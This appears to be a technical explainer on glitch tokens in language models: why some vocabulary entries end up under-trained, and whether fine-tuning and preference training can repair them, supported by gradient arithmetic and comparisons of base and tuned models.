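# Can fine-tuning and preference training remove anomalous-token behaviours in language models?

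## Tokens, embeddings and how a token becomes anomalous

An anomalous token, or glitch token, is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model fail at tasks as simple as copying it out. A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to answer people. A model that can write a competent essay may still respond to one particular string with a different word, an apology or a run of punctuation. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding these tokens, attributes them to scarce training data and to inconsistencies in how text is converted into tokens. Developers already train their models on examples of good behaviour before release, so this training is an obvious remedy. How much it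 can fix depends on what a token is and on where in the model the failure occurs.

### From text to tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number in that list. Each entry, called a token, is a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and some recent models have more than 250,000. A token usually includes the space before a word, so " dog" and "dog" are separate entries.

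Most current models get their list from byte-pair encoding, a compression method of the 1990s that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to language. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary has the size its designer wants. Their toy text has four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. With a dot for the end of a word, the first four merges are r + · into r·, l + o into lo, lo + w into low, and e + r· into er·. Each of these pairs occurs in two of the four words. The word "lower" does not appear in the text, but the same merges in the same order deal with it:

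l o w e r · → l o w e r· → lo w e r· → low e r· → low er·

The result is two tokens that both appear in other words. The method is attractive because it can represent any word, including new ones, with a vocabulary of fixed size.

After merging lo and w into low, the procedure also keeps lo in the vocabulary, whether or not any text still needs it. Sennrich and colleagues noted this in a footnote. Their vocabulary contained "safeguar", but every occurrence of it in the training text had merged into "safeguard". They met no such symbol when translating new text, and remarked that undoing a few merges would solve the problem if it arose. Developers also build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on a smaller body of text, and nothing in the method guarantees that the two bodies of text match.

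### Two rows for every token

A token's number is only an index, which the model uses to look up one row in a table. This row, called the token's embedding row, is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. The rest of the network starts from this row when it computes anything about the token. The row's values are arbitrary at first, and training gradually changes them so that tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar rows.

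At the other end, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h and compares it with a table that holds one output row uᵢ for each token i. The score of a token is the dot product uᵢ · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and the model turns scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h).

A token can therefore go wrong at the input or the output. A bad embedding row garbles the network's input, while a bad output row keeps the token from ever being the most likely next one, even when the rest of the network has correctly computed what should follow. Some models, including GPT-2, use a single table for both, which is called tied embeddings. GPT-J and the Meta Llama models studied in this research use two separate tables.

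Training sets the rows along with all the other weights. In pre-training, by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

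Preference training instead uses comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), these judgments train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of itself. DPO (direct preference optimization) has no reward model and directly trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, again relative to the reference model.

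Fine-tuning and preference training, together called post-training, change a model's weights but ordinarily not its tokenizer. Whether they change the rows of a token missing from their examples depends on which weights the training signal reaches.

### The discovery of 2023

In January 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins, working in the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, clustered the embedding rows of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Most of the clusters were recognisable groups of related words. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept coming up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, these were the tokens closest to the centre of all the embedding rows.

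Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for the strings and found little, so they tried ChatGPT. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions produced evasions, insults and invented spellings. By the time the findings appeared in February 2023, a test of the whole vocabulary had identified 374 tokens that were not reliably copied. Rumbelow and Watkins judged 133 "truly weird" and the other 241 merely confused. Many of the milder cases were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which came back as "physics".

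Closeness to the centre does not reliably mark a token as anomalous. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the same tokens tended to lie as far from the centre as possible. Given a prompt with three worked examples of copying, GPT2-xl also reproduced more of the anomalous tokens, 43 of 85, against 18 for the smallest GPT-2 and 17 for GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centre might itself hinder copying, or that the tokens' embedding rows had stayed near their starting values, which could differ from model to model. Three models are too few to choose between these explanations. In the control condition, GPT-J copied 100 out of 100 ordinary words and 100 out of 100 nonsense strings, so the unfamiliarity of a string cannot explain its failures. The model receives a nonsense string as several well-used tokens, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token with its own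 embedding row.

### How such tokens get into a vocabulary

The leading explanation is that the tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the names of users of a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's text to become single tokens. If the model's training data then excluded those threads, the tokens remained in the vocabulary with embedding rows that pre-training had hardly used.

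*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides the best evidence for this, because several of the models it examines share a tokenizer but differ in training data. Land and Bartolo ranked each model's tokens by signs of under-training in the weights, tested the top 2 per cent, and confirmed a token as under-trained if repetitive prompts never raised its probability to 1 per cent. GPT-2 Medium had 49 confirmed tokens out of 999 tested. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2.

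That pair of models also differs in other respects, including whether their embeddings are tied. A second pair is a somewhat cleaner comparison. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed anomalous tokens out of 993, while OLMo v1.7, which has essentially the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in it, and the warning signs in the weights correlated closely with those counts.

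Very little text can create such a token. Several long under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, were traced to a single document illustrating how long a Java variable name can be.

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post about the GPT-2 vocabulary, disputes part of this account. It reports no occurrence of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, but argues that deliberate exclusion is unlikely to explain most anomalous tokens. It attributes many of them to the merging procedure. For example, the token " practition" occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly through misspellings and stray line breaks, while " practitioner", which has its own token, occurs 9,942 times.

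Token numbers also support the merging account, since they follow the order of merging. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, which suggests that the shorter string hardly existed outside the longer one. The two accounts can be reconciled, because filtering and merging both leave tokens that seldom or never appeared in the model's training, and a single vocabulary can contain many of each kind.

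The distinction still affects how users encounter a failure. A username that is under-trained as a whole string causes problems whenever someone types it. A word fragment normally stays inside its parent word and becomes a separate token only when the text is slightly irregular. For example, the GPT-2 tokenizer splits the misspelling "practitionerr" into " practition" and "err". Rarity alone does not determine whether a fragment behaves anomalously. In GPT-2, "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, behaved anomalously, while " volunte", with 34, did not. Fragments remain a problem in current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *GlitchPatch* that "rastructure" fails in Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model from Alibaba, while "Infrastructure" works normally.

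Some tokens are incomplete byte sequences. Most text is stored in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters (including unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) and two to four bytes for every other character. Many tokenizers merge bytes rather than characters, so a token may hold only two bytes of a three-byte Chinese character and correspond to no printable text. Many vocabularies also contain single bytes that valid UTF-8 never uses, so their embedding rows get no training as inputs. Land and Bartolo left incomplete sequences out of their prompting tests because it is hard to put one in a prompt.

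### Three tests: repeat, spell, count

Research on anomalous tokens needs a definition that does not depend on how strange an answer looks. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, based on three tasks, that later work has largely kept. The model has to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and state its length. For "Hello" the correct answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt includes worked examples and the opening words of the answer, which discourages the model from refusing or chatting. The model always outputs the most likely next token.

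A token scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails, and its glitch score is minus the sum of the three results. A token that passes all three tests scores −3. The threshold is −2, so a token that fails any one test counts as anomalous.

The repetition, spelling and length tests measure slightly different things. A model can repeat a token without having learned which letters it contains, so spelling requires more knowledge than repetition. When Tang and colleagues ran all three tests on ten models, about 55 per cent of the failing tokens failed repetition. The models repeated another 23 per cent correctly but misspelled them, and the remaining 22 per cent failed only the length test.

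The failures in the last group may not be caused by the tokens themselves, since counting characters is hard for language models in general. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes the length test, and infer that the failures belong largely to particular tokens. This supports their view but doesn't rule out that the failing tokens are simply longer or harder to count. The share of a vocabulary that fails also depends on the definition. It is 12 to 20 per cent under the any-of-three rule and typically 0.1 to 1 per cent under the stricter check in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

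Models that share a tokenizer can have different anomalous tokens. Li and colleagues compared two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights and the same tokenizer, and found that only about a third of their anomalous tokens overlapped. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a tokenizer, the overlap was 65 per cent. Which of the tokenizer's tokens become anomalous depends on each model's size and training.

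### Where a failure can lie

A failed test is compatible with three quite different faults.

The fault may be a learned association, meaning a response the network has learned to give when it reads the token. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to repeat a derogatory word, which the rule counts as a failure. The token's rows are presumably sound in that case, because the model has to identify the word to refuse it. Llama 2's 13-billion-weight chat model gave "werden", the infinitive, for the German "wurden". That looks like a well-learned meaning overriding the exact form. Post-training is well suited to faults of this kind because it is meant to change what a model does with inputs it can already process.

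The fault may also lie in the token's embedding row or output row. If pre-training hardly updated the embedding row, the network receives a vector with no particular meaning, and its answer depends on whatever that vector happens to resemble. Training on good examples that don't contain the token may improve the model's general behaviour without making the row meaningful.

Tokenization is the remaining candidate explanation. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, about the game studio Nitrome. When the prompt had a space after "The", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes. The model had evidently learned about the studio, but it did not use that knowledge when the tokenizer merged the name with "The".

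The last two faults often occur together, as in this example, where the row is poor and the tokenizer maps text to it. Fixing either would be enough, which complicates diagnosis because a repair can succeed without addressing the original cause. Feeding in the same text as different tokens is still a useful check. If the failure disappears, the model can handle the string and the problem lies with the single token. If it persists however the text is split, the cause is more likely to be a learned association or a lack of ability at the task.

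### Removed, or only changed

On the strictest reading, a failure is removed when the token passes all three tests in wordings not used in the repair, and tokens that used to pass still do. Tang and colleagues measure these two conditions with a fix rate, the share of a model's anomalous tokens that become normal, and a regression rate, the share of normal tokens that begin to fail. The separate wordings matter because a model can learn the right response to one form of question and little else. A developer who trains and tests with "repeat this string" may measure only whether the model has learned to answer that sentence.

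A failure has merely changed if the token still fails but the output looks different. Li and colleagues sorted wrong answers into five kinds: slight misspellings, statements of inability, unrelated completions, echoes of the question, and random characters. Unrelated completions, the kind that made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous, made up 9.66 per cent of text-davinci-003's repetition failures and 0.78 per cent of GPT-4's, while random characters rose from 53 to 72 per cent. The two models differ in tokenizer, size and training data, so these figures don't establish that post-training caused the shift. But a few striking transcripts could be misleading evidence of a repair, because a model that used to answer "distribute" and now politely asks which string the user means still fails the repetition test.

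A token that the model can now copy but still misspells has improved, but it remains anomalous under the any-of-three rule. The fix rate alone does not reflect this partial repair, so it is worth looking at the results of each test separately.

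## Theory: which weights post-training can change

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions of the next token get worse. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A weight with a zero gradient stays the same unless the training program also applies weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. How far fine-tuning can repair an anomalous token therefore depends partly on which of the token's weights have a nonzero gradient on the training examples, and on the direction of that gradient.

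### The gradients of the two rows

For a single prediction, let sᵢ = uᵢ · h be the score of token i, with uᵢ its output row and h the network's summary of the text so far. If t is the correct next token, the loss is

L = −log pₜ = −sₜ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to one score gives pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The output row affects the loss only through its score, so its gradient is

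∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h,

which is also the form that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive. Training moves against the gradient. It adds a multiple of h to the correct token's row, which raises that token's score in similar contexts, and subtracts a multiple of h from every other row in proportion to the probability that the model gave the token.

If a token is never the correct answer in the training examples, training only pushes its score down. The push is usually tiny. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and an unused token 10⁻⁸, the gradient on the correct token's row is 50 million times larger than the gradient on the unused token's row. The push is strongest in the contexts where the model gives the unused token the most probability, which may include the few where that token would have been right.

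The embedding row behaves differently because the network looks it up only where its token occurs. Its gradient is a sum over those positions:

∂L/∂eᵥ = Σ ∂L/∂zₖ, over the positions k where token v occurs,

with zₖ standing for the list of numbers that enters the network at position k. If v occurs nowhere in the batch, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero. A million fine-tuning examples without " SolidGoldMagikarp" give its embedding row no gradient at all.

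Even an example that contains the token may usefully train only one of its rows. Developers often compute the loss on the answer alone. A token in the question still affects the answer, so its embedding row gets a gradient, but the gradient on its output row raises the token's score only if the token also appears in the answer. Training a model to reply "I don't recognise that string" would therefore teach it a response to the token while continuing to lower the token's own score. A copying example, with the token in both the question and the answer, trains both rows in the useful direction.

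The same arithmetic applies to pre-training, which explains how the rows became poor. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) estimates from token frequencies in a Wikipedia corpus that, in 200 billion tokens of training text, the rarest token would occur about 1,660 times and a common one about 1.66 billion times. In the paper's Llama-style model with a billion weights, the embedding rows of rare tokens kept getting shorter during training, while those of common tokens kept getting longer.

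### How the optimiser changes the push

The downward push on an output row can be stronger than the formula suggests, because developers rarely use the plain update described above. The standard optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this scales up the updates for rare tokens.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, worked out the consequences in a simplified model with one adjustable score per token. Under plain gradient descent, the downward push on an absent token's score shrinks as the token's probability falls. Under sign descent, an extreme form of the same normalisation in which every update has equal size, the score falls by a fixed amount at every step, however improbable the token is. Adam resembles sign descent until the gradient falls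 well below the small constant Adam adds to the divisor, typically 10⁻⁸, at which point the push shrinks too.

At a fine-tuning learning rate (the step size) of 10⁻⁵, 10,000 equal steps in one direction would move each number in an output row by 0.1, which is large because these numbers are often only a few hundredths. In a real model, h varies between contexts, so many of these steps cancel. Some of the remaining movement may also be the same for every token in the vocabulary, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fine-tuning could still make an absent token noticeably harder to output.

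Rare tokens also end up with less probability than their frequency warrants. Kar derives a formula for the probability at which a rare token settles under RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, assuming the token occurs at even intervals. With one common setting and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that makes up about one in a million of the text ends up with roughly 3 per cent of the probability it should have. The shortfall was larger in simulations with random spacing.

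### Weight decay on unused rows

Decay affects rows that have no gradient. In its usual form, each step multiplies every weight subject to decay by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After T steps at a constant learning rate, a row that nothing else has touched has shrunk by the factor

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT).

Weight decay can shrink an unused row almost to nothing during pre-training, but fine-tuning on other tokens hardly changes what is left. In a pre-training run of 500,000 steps with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, the exponent is −15, so the row shrinks to about a three-millionth of its starting length. Real schedules lower the learning rate as training proceeds. If it averages half its peak, the exponent is −7.5 and the row shrinks to about 1/1,800 of its starting length. In a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ with the same decay,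 the exponent is −0.01 and the row loses about 1 per cent of its length.

This holds only if the developer applies decay to the embedding table, and some developers don't. Karpathy's minGPT, a small teaching implementation, exempts embeddings from decay, and so does the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's version of Adam for embedding rows also omits decay. Without decay, an unused embedding row in a model with separate tables stays at its random starting value. Land and Bartolo use the length of the embedding row as a warning sign in both cases, because an unused row is either near zero or near its initial value, which is typically small.

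In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) reserved three tokens in each of a series of 100-million-weight models and kept them out of the 15.7 billion tokens of training text. They used these tokens' embeddings as reference points, reasoning that the embeddings of absent tokens do not change. This holds for embedding rows in a separate table without weight decay, but not for output rows, which every training step pushes down.

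### Shared tables and frozen tables

In a model with tied embeddings, the same row serves as a token's input embedding and its output weights, so it receives the sum of both gradients. The row of a token absent from the training data therefore still moves, because the output gradient reaches every row in the table. That gradient pushes the row only towards making the token a less likely output. The token's input embedding changes as a side effect, and nothing in the training signal makes that change an improvement.

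The movement also tends to make unused rows alike. Land and Bartolo note that all of them get similar updates and so come to share a direction, which lets the model give very low scores to every token that is never correct. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove a version of this for gradient descent with weight decay. For two tokens that are never correct, each step multiplies the distance between their output rows by at most

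1 − λη + ηr²p,

where r is the greatest length that h can have and p is the highest probability the model gives either token. The rows draw together whenever r²p is smaller than λ, and a model that fits its data well drives p towards zero. The proof does not cover Adam, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse in small models trained with it, in some cases without any decay.

LoRA prevents these movements if its adapters leave the two tables alone. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to some of them, usually in the attention layers (which combine information from different positions) and the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately). Every row in the tables then keeps its exact value, since weight decay doesn't change frozen weights either. Any improvement on an anomalous token must come from how the other layers process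 its row, and trained LoRA repairs do exist.

### Identical rows

Training the other layers cannot succeed in one case, when two tokens, a and b, have identical embedding rows. A prompt containing a and the same prompt with b in its place then give the network the same numbers, so every later layer computes the same result for both, whatever its weights.

If the task is to repeat the token, the model outputs a with probability p(a) and b with probability p(b), whichever of the two prompts it receives. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so the average probability of a correct answer is at most one half. A model that always outputs its most likely token gets at least one of the two prompts wrong. More data, a better reward model or a larger network would not change this as long as the rows stay equal and the tokenizer keeps producing those tokens.

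Exact equality is rare, but near-equality causes a milder version of the problem. Jaiswal and colleagues prove a bound for a single feed-forward layer. Suppose that the layer's inputs for two tokens differ by at most δ, that the task needs outputs that differ by C, and that the layer can stretch differences between inputs by at most a factor of L. Then for at least one of the tokens the output is wrong by at least

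(C − Lδ) / 2.

Training can increase L, so this makes repair harder but not impossible. However, a layer that magnifies one tiny difference tends to magnify others too, including irrelevant ones. Jaiswal and colleagues also found very small distances between ordinary pairs of tokens, such as two drug names or two years, through most layers of a billion-weight model. Language models often handle such pairs correctly, so a small distance alone does not show that a pair is beyond repair. The distance has to be judged against how much the later layers can stretch it.

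Weight decay can come close to producing the impossible case. In the pre-training example, entries that began near 0.02 would end near 6 × 10⁻⁹. Many models rescale each list of numbers to a standard length before passing it to a layer, but the rescaling includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, so rows this short stay close to zero. The network could still recognise a single token with such a row, because no other token would have one, but it can hardly distinguish several hundred of them from each other.

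### Distinct but untrained rows

A row that pre-training never updated can still identify its token if it differs from all the others. It almost always does, because a row's starting value is a random list of a few thousand numbers, and such lists are rarely close together. The network has learned nothing about the token, but in later training it can learn something about it, or learn a general rule, such as "output whatever stands between the quotation marks", that applies to any token with a distinct row.

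A transformer can struggle to copy a token it has not seen in training. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one attention layer and tied embeddings to return its input for tokens A, B and C, then tested it on D. They proved that when embedding rows have very many entries, the loss on D does not fall early in training, even though the rule is the same. Adding a direct path that carries the embedding row to the output makes copying possible.

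Lazić and colleagues tested this idea in deeper models, with 60 to 75 million weights, on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?" Each symbol was a single token, and 100 tokens never appeared in training. Standard models solved puzzles with familiar symbols but failed when even one symbol was new. They failed partly because they skipped the new token in their written reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one, as training had taught them never to output it. Adding a direct copying path helped with one new symbol if the training puzzles were varied enough. It didn't help when all the symbols were new, since the unused rows had by then collapsed to nearly the same values.

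When the researchers froze all the rows at their random starting values, every model could handle new symbols, and those with the copying path did best. The rest of the network was the same as before, so the main obstacles had been the collapsed rows and the network's learned tendency to suppress them. This is good evidence that a model can use an untrained row, although only for small models on one kind of puzzle. Freezing is also a poor fit for general-purpose models, which usually benefit from embeddings that carry meaning.

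Lazić and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model on similar puzzles. This Google model has one billion weights, tied embeddings and 99 deliberately unused tokens. With English adjectives or letters as symbols, it reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps, but with the unused tokens it needed about 5,000. These training examples contained the tokens, so both rows got useful gradients. Fine-tuning on a token can evidently repair it, though this takes roughly ten times as many steps as teaching the same skill with ordinary tokens.

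### Side effects through shared layers

All tokens pass through the same attention and feed-forward layers. When fine-tuning changes those layers, the model's behaviour on an absent token v generally changes too. For a small step the change in its output is approximately

Δf(v) ≈ J(v) · Δθ,

where Δθ is the change in the shared weights and J(v) describes how sensitive the output for v is to each of them. The training examples determine Δθ entirely through other tokens.

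The side effect on v may be good, bad or neutral. If v has a distinct row and the examples teach copying in general, the model may get better at copying v. If v's row lies near that of an ordinary word, the model may respond more politely and fluently to the wrong word. A model trained to admit confusion may also do so for v, apologising instead of giving an unrelated completion. A changed answer to an anomalous token is therefore weak evidence that training has repaired it, since we would expect the answer to change even if no example had contained the token.

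### What preference training can promote

Preference training adds a constraint of its own, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a model π that gives answers y to prompts x and earns rewards r(x, y), the standard RLHF objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over the model's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers and measures how far the two models differ. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference.

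For a single prompt the optimum can be found by hand. Adding a little probability to an answer changes the objective at a rate of r − β log(π/π_ref) − β. At the optimum this rate must be equal for all answers, since otherwise shifting probability from one to another would improve the result. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use the same expression as the ideal target of one step of reinforcement learning. DPO has the same optimum but approaches it by way of chosen and rejected answers.

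The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability needs a very large multiplier to become likely. Suppose that the correct repetition of an anomalous token has probability 10⁻⁶, that it receives a reward of 1 while every other answer receives 0, and that β is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, which raises the probability of the correct answer to only about 2.2 per cent. The model therefore still fails the repetition test almost every time, even if preference training reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Token probabilities from GPT-3 and its tuned versions are consistent with this kind of reweighting.

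The result is very sensitive to β and the reference probability. With β at 0.05, the probability of the correct answer would reach 99.8 per cent. At the original β, it would reach 99.6 per cent if earlier fine-tuning had raised the reference probability to 1 per cent. The example shows that preference training can amplify a partial repair much more easily than it can create one. The calculation also assumes that the model can reach the optimum for each prompt separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts, and if two tokens have identical rows, it cannot produce the ideal answers under any reward.

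Reaching the optimum is a further difficulty. As Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, set out, reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from answers that the model itself samples:

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

An answer that is never sampled earns no reward, so nothing directly raises its probability. Suppose a training run includes 10,000 prompts about the anomalous token, far more than a developer is likely to include by accident, and samples 16 answers to each. If the correct answer has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the chance that it appears at least once is about 15 per cent. Some methods score each answer against the average of its group, and in these the reward provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group are equally bad.

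If some wrong answers receive higher rewards than others, the model learns to give the higher-scoring wrong answer. For example, a reward model that scores a polite request for clarification higher than the word "distribute" would reinforce the request. DPO partly avoids the sampling problem because a person can write the correct repetition into a preference pair without the model having to produce it first. However, someone has to know that the token is a problem and include it in the preference data.

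### Which weights post-training moves

Several groups have compared individual weights before and after post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined public models trained with seven methods, including DPO. These methods left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices inside the network rather than concentrated in a few layers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged.

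The number of weights that changed depended far more on the source of the training text than on the penalty for diverging from the reference model. In a controlled comparison, reinforcement learning left 69.8 per cent of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself left about 90 per cent unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left less than 10 per cent unchanged. One would expect small changes when a model trains on answers to which it already assigns high probability, but correct responses to anomalous tokens are seldom among them.

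These percentages overstate how much of the network is inactive. Most training programs run the model in bfloat16, a number format with about three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 per cent showed no change once rounded to that format. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to be visible after rounding. At the typical learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 full steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to appear in the rounded version.

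Zhu and colleagues reached a similar view. Using a test that accounts for rounding, they found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning under this better measurement, but the exact figures depend on number format and learning rate.

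For anomalous tokens, the important weights are those in the embedding and output tables. Wu and colleagues measured the changes in each layer of models with seven billion weights. Reinforcement learning rarely changed the embedding table and made few changes to the output table. Supervised fine-tuning almost never changed the embedding table but altered the output table substantially. This is consistent with how gradients reach the two tables. Most tokens do not occur in a given set of maths problems, so their embedding rows do not change, while every output row receives some gradient at every step.

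The agreement is only rough, for two reasons. A figure for a whole table combines tokens that occurred in the training data with tokens that did not. Wu and colleagues also counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵, so a row that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero could change by a large proportion without being counted. Most of these models were trained using automatic checks of maths and code, not human preferences, but Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern of change in two Llama models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO.

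Google released Gemma 3 both before and after instruction tuning, so the two versions show how tuning changes unused rows. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely the rows of the 99 unused tokens point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average barely changed in the model with 1 billion weights, from 0.79 before tuning to 0.78 after. It fell from 0.43 to 0.33 in the 4-billion model, from 0.33 to 0.23 in the 12-billion model and from 0.29 to 0.24 in the 27-billion model. Tuning therefore made the unused rows somewhat less alike in the larger models, but they remained far more alike than the rows of ordinary tokens, which never averaged more than 0.09.

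Some tokens that are in use moved the other way. In the one-billion-weight model, the similarity between the rows for a closing HTML heading tag and a run of closing punctuation rose from −0.044 to 0.273 during instruction tuning. Tokens from non-Latin scripts often showed the same drift. Lazić and colleagues suspect that such tokens were rare or absent in the tuning data, though they could not check. They doubt that the drift does much harm to the model's abilities. If they are right about the cause, instruction tuning made tokens that were rare or absent in its data slightly harder to distinguish.

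## Base models compared with their tuned versions

If post-training rarely repairs an anomalous token's rows, a tuned model should fail on most of the same tokens as its base model, though perhaps with different answers. Giving both models the same tokens tests this directly, but few such comparisons exist. The most detailed ones date from 2023, cover OpenAI's GPT-3 family and rely mostly on a few tokens.

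### Failures in untuned models

Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-2 and GPT-J to repeat strings, using the same prompts that had drawn strange answers from GPT-3. These base models almost never complied. Their failure proves little by itself, because a base model may treat a request as the opening of a story. The three-shot prompt avoids this problem by showing the model three examples of copying. The examples included upper and lower case, letters and digits, and strings with and without a leading space.

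GPT2-xl copied only about half of the 85 anomalous tokens, and GPT2-small and GPT-J copied about a fifth. On other strings, GPT-J made no mistakes. GPT2-xl copied 98 of 100 random English words and 94 of 100 nonsense strings, and GPT2-small copied 82 and 89. GPT2-small probably failed on some of the anomalous tokens because it copies poorly in general, but that can't explain GPT-J's failures. None of the three models had assistant training, so the fault must come from pre-training or the tokenizer.

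Base models also gave some of the evasive answers. GPT-2 and GPT-J sometimes answered the direct requests with chatbot-like apologies, such as "I'm really, really, really sorry, but I'm unable to do that". GPT2-xl occasionally made grandiose claims instead, including one about being the most powerful entity in the universe. An apology from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that post-training taught it to apologise.

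Other oddities are harder to attribute to either the base model or its tuning. Rumbelow and Watkins collected thousands of answers from davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and estimated that 15 per cent of them contained the fragment " newcom". GPT-2 and GPT-J did not do this. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that something in the layout of GPT-3's embeddings was responsible. Instruction tuning is an equally possible cause, and telling the two apart would require the same test on an untuned GPT-3.

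Larger surveys have also found anomalous tokens in base models, but they don't compare a base model with its own tuned version. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. Their closest comparison is between two models in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family. They confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidate tokens in the 32-billion-weight base model and 2,047 of 2,968 in the chat version of the 72-billion-weight model. The difference in size could explain the drop as easily as tuning could. In Google's Gemma family, the number of confirmed tokens fell from 3,161 in the 2-billion-weight model to 800 in the 7-billion-weight model, although in Llama 2 it rose from 20 in the smallest model to 32 in the largest.

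One derived model suggests that under-trained tokens can survive further training. Rakuten, a Japanese company, built its 7-billion-weight model by adding Japanese tokens to a Mistral model and continuing the pre-training, which usually involves far more text than fine-tuning. Rakuten's model still has some of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found in Mistral's own models, such as " febbra", a fragment of the Italian word for February.

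### One token across the GPT-3 family

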